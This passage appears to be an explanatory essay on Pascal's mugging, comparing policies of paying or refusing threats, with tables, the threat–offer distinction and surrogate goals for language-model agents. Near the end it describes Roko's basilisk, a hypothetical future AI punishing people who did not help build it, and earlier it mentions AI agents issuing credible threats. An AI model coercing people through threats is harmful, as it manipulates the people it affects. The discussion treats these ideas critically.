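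Neither theory recommends refusing every threat, though. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A refuser then loses $900 on average, which is still less than the $1,000 lost by paying. If her error rate rises above 0.1%, refusing costs more than paying, so Yudkowsky and Soares's theory recommends paying. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake instead of $1 million, an error rate of one in a googolplex would be more than enough for the theory to recommend paying.

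### Two kinds of threatener

A strategic mugger makes a threat only if he thinks the victim is likely to pay. A non-strategic mugger threatens anyone he meets and punishes everyone who refuses, perhaps because he enjoys it. A policy of refusing deters strategic muggers but not non-strategic ones.

Suppose paying costs 1 unit, and an agent known for paying would meet 1,000 strategic muggers in its lifetime, all bluffing. Suppose there is also a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that it will meet one non-strategic mugger with real powers, who will inflict a loss of N if it refuses and leave it alone if it pays.

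| Threatened loss N | Expected cost of always paying | Expected cost of always refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1,000 | 0.000001 |
| 10²⁰ | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10²¹ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Refusing is the better policy for any threat below 10²¹ units. If a reputation for paying attracted a million bluffers instead of a thousand, the limit would rise to 10²⁴. But the number of muggers is finite, so the limit is too, and the non-strategic mugger can always choose an N large enough to make paying the better policy.

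The agent might try to pay only when the threat is above the limit. But a bluffer can name a larger number just as easily, so every bluffer would, and the agent would be paying everyone again.

An agent that pays may also run out of money before the real mugger arrives. Suppose its reputation attracts a billion bluffers, it has a million units to spend, and the real mugger is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue. The agent has only a one in a thousand chance of still having money when he comes. Spending everything lowers its chance of punishment by 10⁻²¹, which is worth a million units only if N is above 10²⁷. This is a good reason not to pay most muggers, but a large enough N would still make paying worthwhile.

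Refusing has a stronger advantage if some strategic muggers have real powers. Suppose there is a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that such a being exists, that it would threaten the agent only if the agent had a reputation for paying, and that it punishes one payer in ten by mistake. Paying then carries a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of punishment from this being, which is ten times the 10⁻¹⁸ chance that the non-strategic mugger punishes the agent for refusing. Raising N therefore strengthens the case for refusing.

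This is the best argument for the policy, because it holds however large the threat is. But if the being mistakenly punishes only one payer in a thousand, the chance of punishment for paying falls to 10⁻¹⁹, and a large enough threat once again favours paying. The agent would need to know how often beings it has never met make mistakes, and how many of them care about its reputation.

Muggers can make commitments too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if AI agents could bind themselves to cooperate, which would help them trust one another, they might also be able to make credible threats. A strategic mugger becomes non-strategic if, before he finds out what his victims will do, he binds himself to punish every refusal. He has a reason to do this if he expects some of them to give in, just as they have a reason to commit to refusing before he commits to punishing them.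 The forum post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* predicts that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds several common arguments for that prediction unconvincing and overconfident.

### A record that depends on reputation

An agent that changes its policy also changes who threatens it, so what it learned under the old policy may mislead it under the new one. Suppose an agent is known to pay, and every year 999 strategic muggers and one non-strategic mugger threaten it. If the agent quietly refuses 100 of these threats at random, there is a 90% chance that the non-strategic mugger's threat isn't among them, in which case nothing happens and refusing looks safe.

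The agent then announces that it will never pay again. The 999 strategic muggers stay away, and the only threat it receives the next year comes from the one mugger who will carry it out. The chance that a refusal leads to punishment has risen from one in a thousand to certainty, although the muggers haven't changed. To choose a policy, the agent needs to know how many punishments a year it would suffer under each one, and it can't work that out from the proportion of threats that are real.

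A payer who receives 1,000 threats a year may also make the opposite mistake of expecting to face 1,000 angry muggers a year if it refuses, when nearly all of them would stop coming.

Laplace's rule of succession assumes a fixed rate of punishment, but the rate changes when the agent's reputation affects who threatens it. If the agent made its billion unpunished refusals while muggers still hoped it would pay, those refusals are weak evidence about whether a mugger who knows it always refuses, and threatens it anyway, will carry out the threat.

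An agent that judges each threat separately can alternate between refusing and paying. While bluffers are common, any particular threat is probably empty, so the agent refuses. Its refusals drive the bluffers away, and the few threats that remain are probably real, so it starts to pay. The payments then bring the bluffers back. Committing to a policy stops the cycle, but to choose the policy, the agent must estimate how muggers would respond to a reputation it may never have had.

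### Threats, offers and warnings

A commitment to refuse threats doesn't cover every version of the mugging. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that Yudkowsky's version disappears if the victim commits to ignoring blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. But Bostrom's mugger offers a trade instead of making a threat, and the trade is excellent for Pascal by his own figures.

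Accepting offers like this also affects one's reputation. A commenter under the post points out that anyone could then make Pascal the same offer as often as they liked. If each payment of $10 had a one in a quadrillion chance of success, the commenter calculates, someone with all the money in the world would still have a 94% chance of spending it all for nothing. Those odds would put most people off, but an agent with unbounded utility would still pay if the promised reward were large enough for the other 6% to justify the expense. Refusing offers discourages liars, but it doesn't protect the agent from missing the reward if a real benefactor comes along.

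Another commenter imagines "Pascal's Reformed Mugger", who offers any amount of utility the victim asks for and wants nothing in return. He makes no profit, so refusing him doesn't remove a bad incentive. The victim still has a problem. If the chance of getting the reward shrinks more slowly than the reward grows, asking for more is always better, so there is no best request.

It is also hard to tell threats from offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion notes that they have the same logical form, since in both one person proposes to do something if and only if the other acts in a certain way. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. The usual test compares the worse of the two outcomes with a baseline, which is how things would normally go. The robber's victim would normally be unharmed, so refusing makes them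 worse off than the baseline, and the proposal is a threat. A customer who turns down a travel agent's holiday is no worse off than the baseline, so the agent's proposal is an offer.

Deciding what counts as normal is difficult. In an example by the philosopher Robert Nozick, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave promises to spare him one beating if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is how the slave expects to be treated, but a threat if the baseline is how he ought to be treated. Nozick suggests using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes this proposal a threat.

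*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a LessWrong post, doubts that "blackmail" names a simple property of a decision problem. According to the post, someone who resolves never to respond to blackmail still relies mostly on intuition to decide which cases count. A commenter gives the example of a passer-by who will rescue a drowning child only for $1,000. The child drowns if the passer-by does nothing, but the demand still feels like blackmail.

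Two other commenters suggest tests that don't depend on a moral baseline. One is whether the agent would prefer that the other person had chosen someone else, as people do with a blackmailer but not with a trader. By this test, Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat and Bostrom's makes an offer, which seems right.

The other test depends on what the person would have done if they thought the agent couldn't respond to incentives. A strategic mugger would have gone away, so his demand is a threat. A non-strategic mugger would have inflicted the punishment anyway, so his demand counts as an offer to spare the agent in return for a payment. An agent that refuses threats and accepts good offers would then pay the non-strategic mugger, which at least agrees with the calculation when N is large. One drawback, according to the commenter who proposed the test, is that it gives people a reason to make themselves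 sadistic so that their threats will look like offers.

A warning differs from both, because the person giving it doesn't control the harm. Ignoring a doctor who says that smoking causes cancer won't reduce the risk. *Extortion and Pascal’s wager*, another LessWrong post, recommends responding to a god who offers heaven and ignoring one who threatens hell. A reply objects that many modern Christians think of hell as a fact about how the universe works rather than a punishment that God chooses. If they are right, refusing to be intimidated does nothing to reduce the danger. Yudkowsky's mugger could likewise claim to be only a messenger, and say that the beings outside the simulation will act whatever anyone thinks of them. The victim would have to estimate how likely this is, and a commitment to refuse threats doesn't help with that.

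### An agent that changes its own values

A promise to refuse is useful only if muggers believe it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström suggest that an artificial agent could rewrite its utility function so that ever giving in to blackmail would bring an enormous loss of utility. It could then let potential blackmailers see the change. They also suggest that an agent might want to make itself immune to Pascal's mugging in a similar way.

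They expect an agent to make such a change only if three conditions hold in most cases: it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can observe at least part of its new utility function. Their examples also show how hard it is to specify what the agent should refuse. Someone who demands $80 when two people have to divide $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but someone who asks for $50 doesn't, and neither does a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95.

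Even with a perfect definition, an enormous penalty for giving in isn't enough. If the penalty is D units, the agent pays when Δ × N > c + D, so the penalty has the same effect as raising the price by D. With Δ at 10⁻¹⁸ and D at a million units, the agent can resist threats of up to about 10²⁴ units, but the mugger can name a larger one. An infinite penalty would protect the agent against every finite threat, but it would then give up anything to avoid the slightest chance of paying a mugger by accident, and might refuse even ordinary purchases. A fix would have to limit how much a threatened harm can count, as bounded utility does.

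In the example with 1,000 bluffers, becoming immune has the same disadvantages as always refusing, so the agent, judging by its present values, should approve of becoming immune only if it expects no threat above 10²¹ units. If there is no limit on N, both expected utilities may be undefined, in which case its present values give it no reason to change.

An agent whose utility is already bounded might well approve of the change, but it has less need of it. An agent that once had unbounded utility would be glad to be immune after the change, but that can't justify making it, since an agent that had rewritten itself to love paying muggers would be just as pleased with the result. A mugger could also threaten to punish the agent for changing, and the agent would have to evaluate that threat with its old values.

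The answer also depends on the agent's decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has already copied an agent's original program and uses the copy to predict whether the agent will pay $100 million to stop a computer virus that would cost it $150 million. The agent can still rewrite itself to refuse. If it reasons causally, it sees that rewriting itself can't affect what the researcher learns from the copy. It expects to face the demand either way, and paying would be cheaper than refusing, so it leaves itself unchanged. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite. An agent that recognises that the copy will reason exactly as it does rewrites itself, and the researcher never releases the virus.

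Another approach is to redirect threats toward harmless targets. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström describe an agent that wants paperclips and gives itself a strong dislike of green ones. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which gives it more of what it originally wanted. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) develops a similar idea for language models. A surrogate goal is something harmless that an agent treats as important, so that people threaten that instead of what matters.

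The agent still has to decide which threats to take seriously. Under one set of instructions in that paper, a model must never give in to empty or silly threats, such as a protester's threat to stop watering their houseplants, and must always give in to highly effective ones. Pascal's mugging fits neither description well, because the threatened harm is enormous but the threat is hardly credible. A surrogate goal also doesn't protect the agent from a non-strategic mugger who attacks what the agent originally cared about.

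### Roko's basilisk

The most notorious threat of this kind, Roko's basilisk, comes from an agent that doesn't exist yet. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI, though otherwise benevolent, might punish people who had heard of it but hadn't helped to create it, because fear of the punishment would encourage people to build it sooner. Yudkowsky removed the post and banned discussion of the idea for five years.

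He also gave reasons to ignore the threat. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't change whether they helped, so a benevolent AI would have no reason to do it. The threat could work only on people who knew in detail how the AI would make decisions, which nobody does. People who refuse to respond to threats give the AI even less reason to adopt a policy of punishment. One can also just as easily imagine an AI that punishes those who did help.

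These are good reasons to think the basilisk is very improbable, but they don't rule out an AI that would punish people for reasons of its own, whatever they had expected it to do. An agent with unbounded utility would still have to weigh that possibility. The agent could also ignore the basilisk for a lifetime without learning anything about the punishment, which can't happen until the AI exists.
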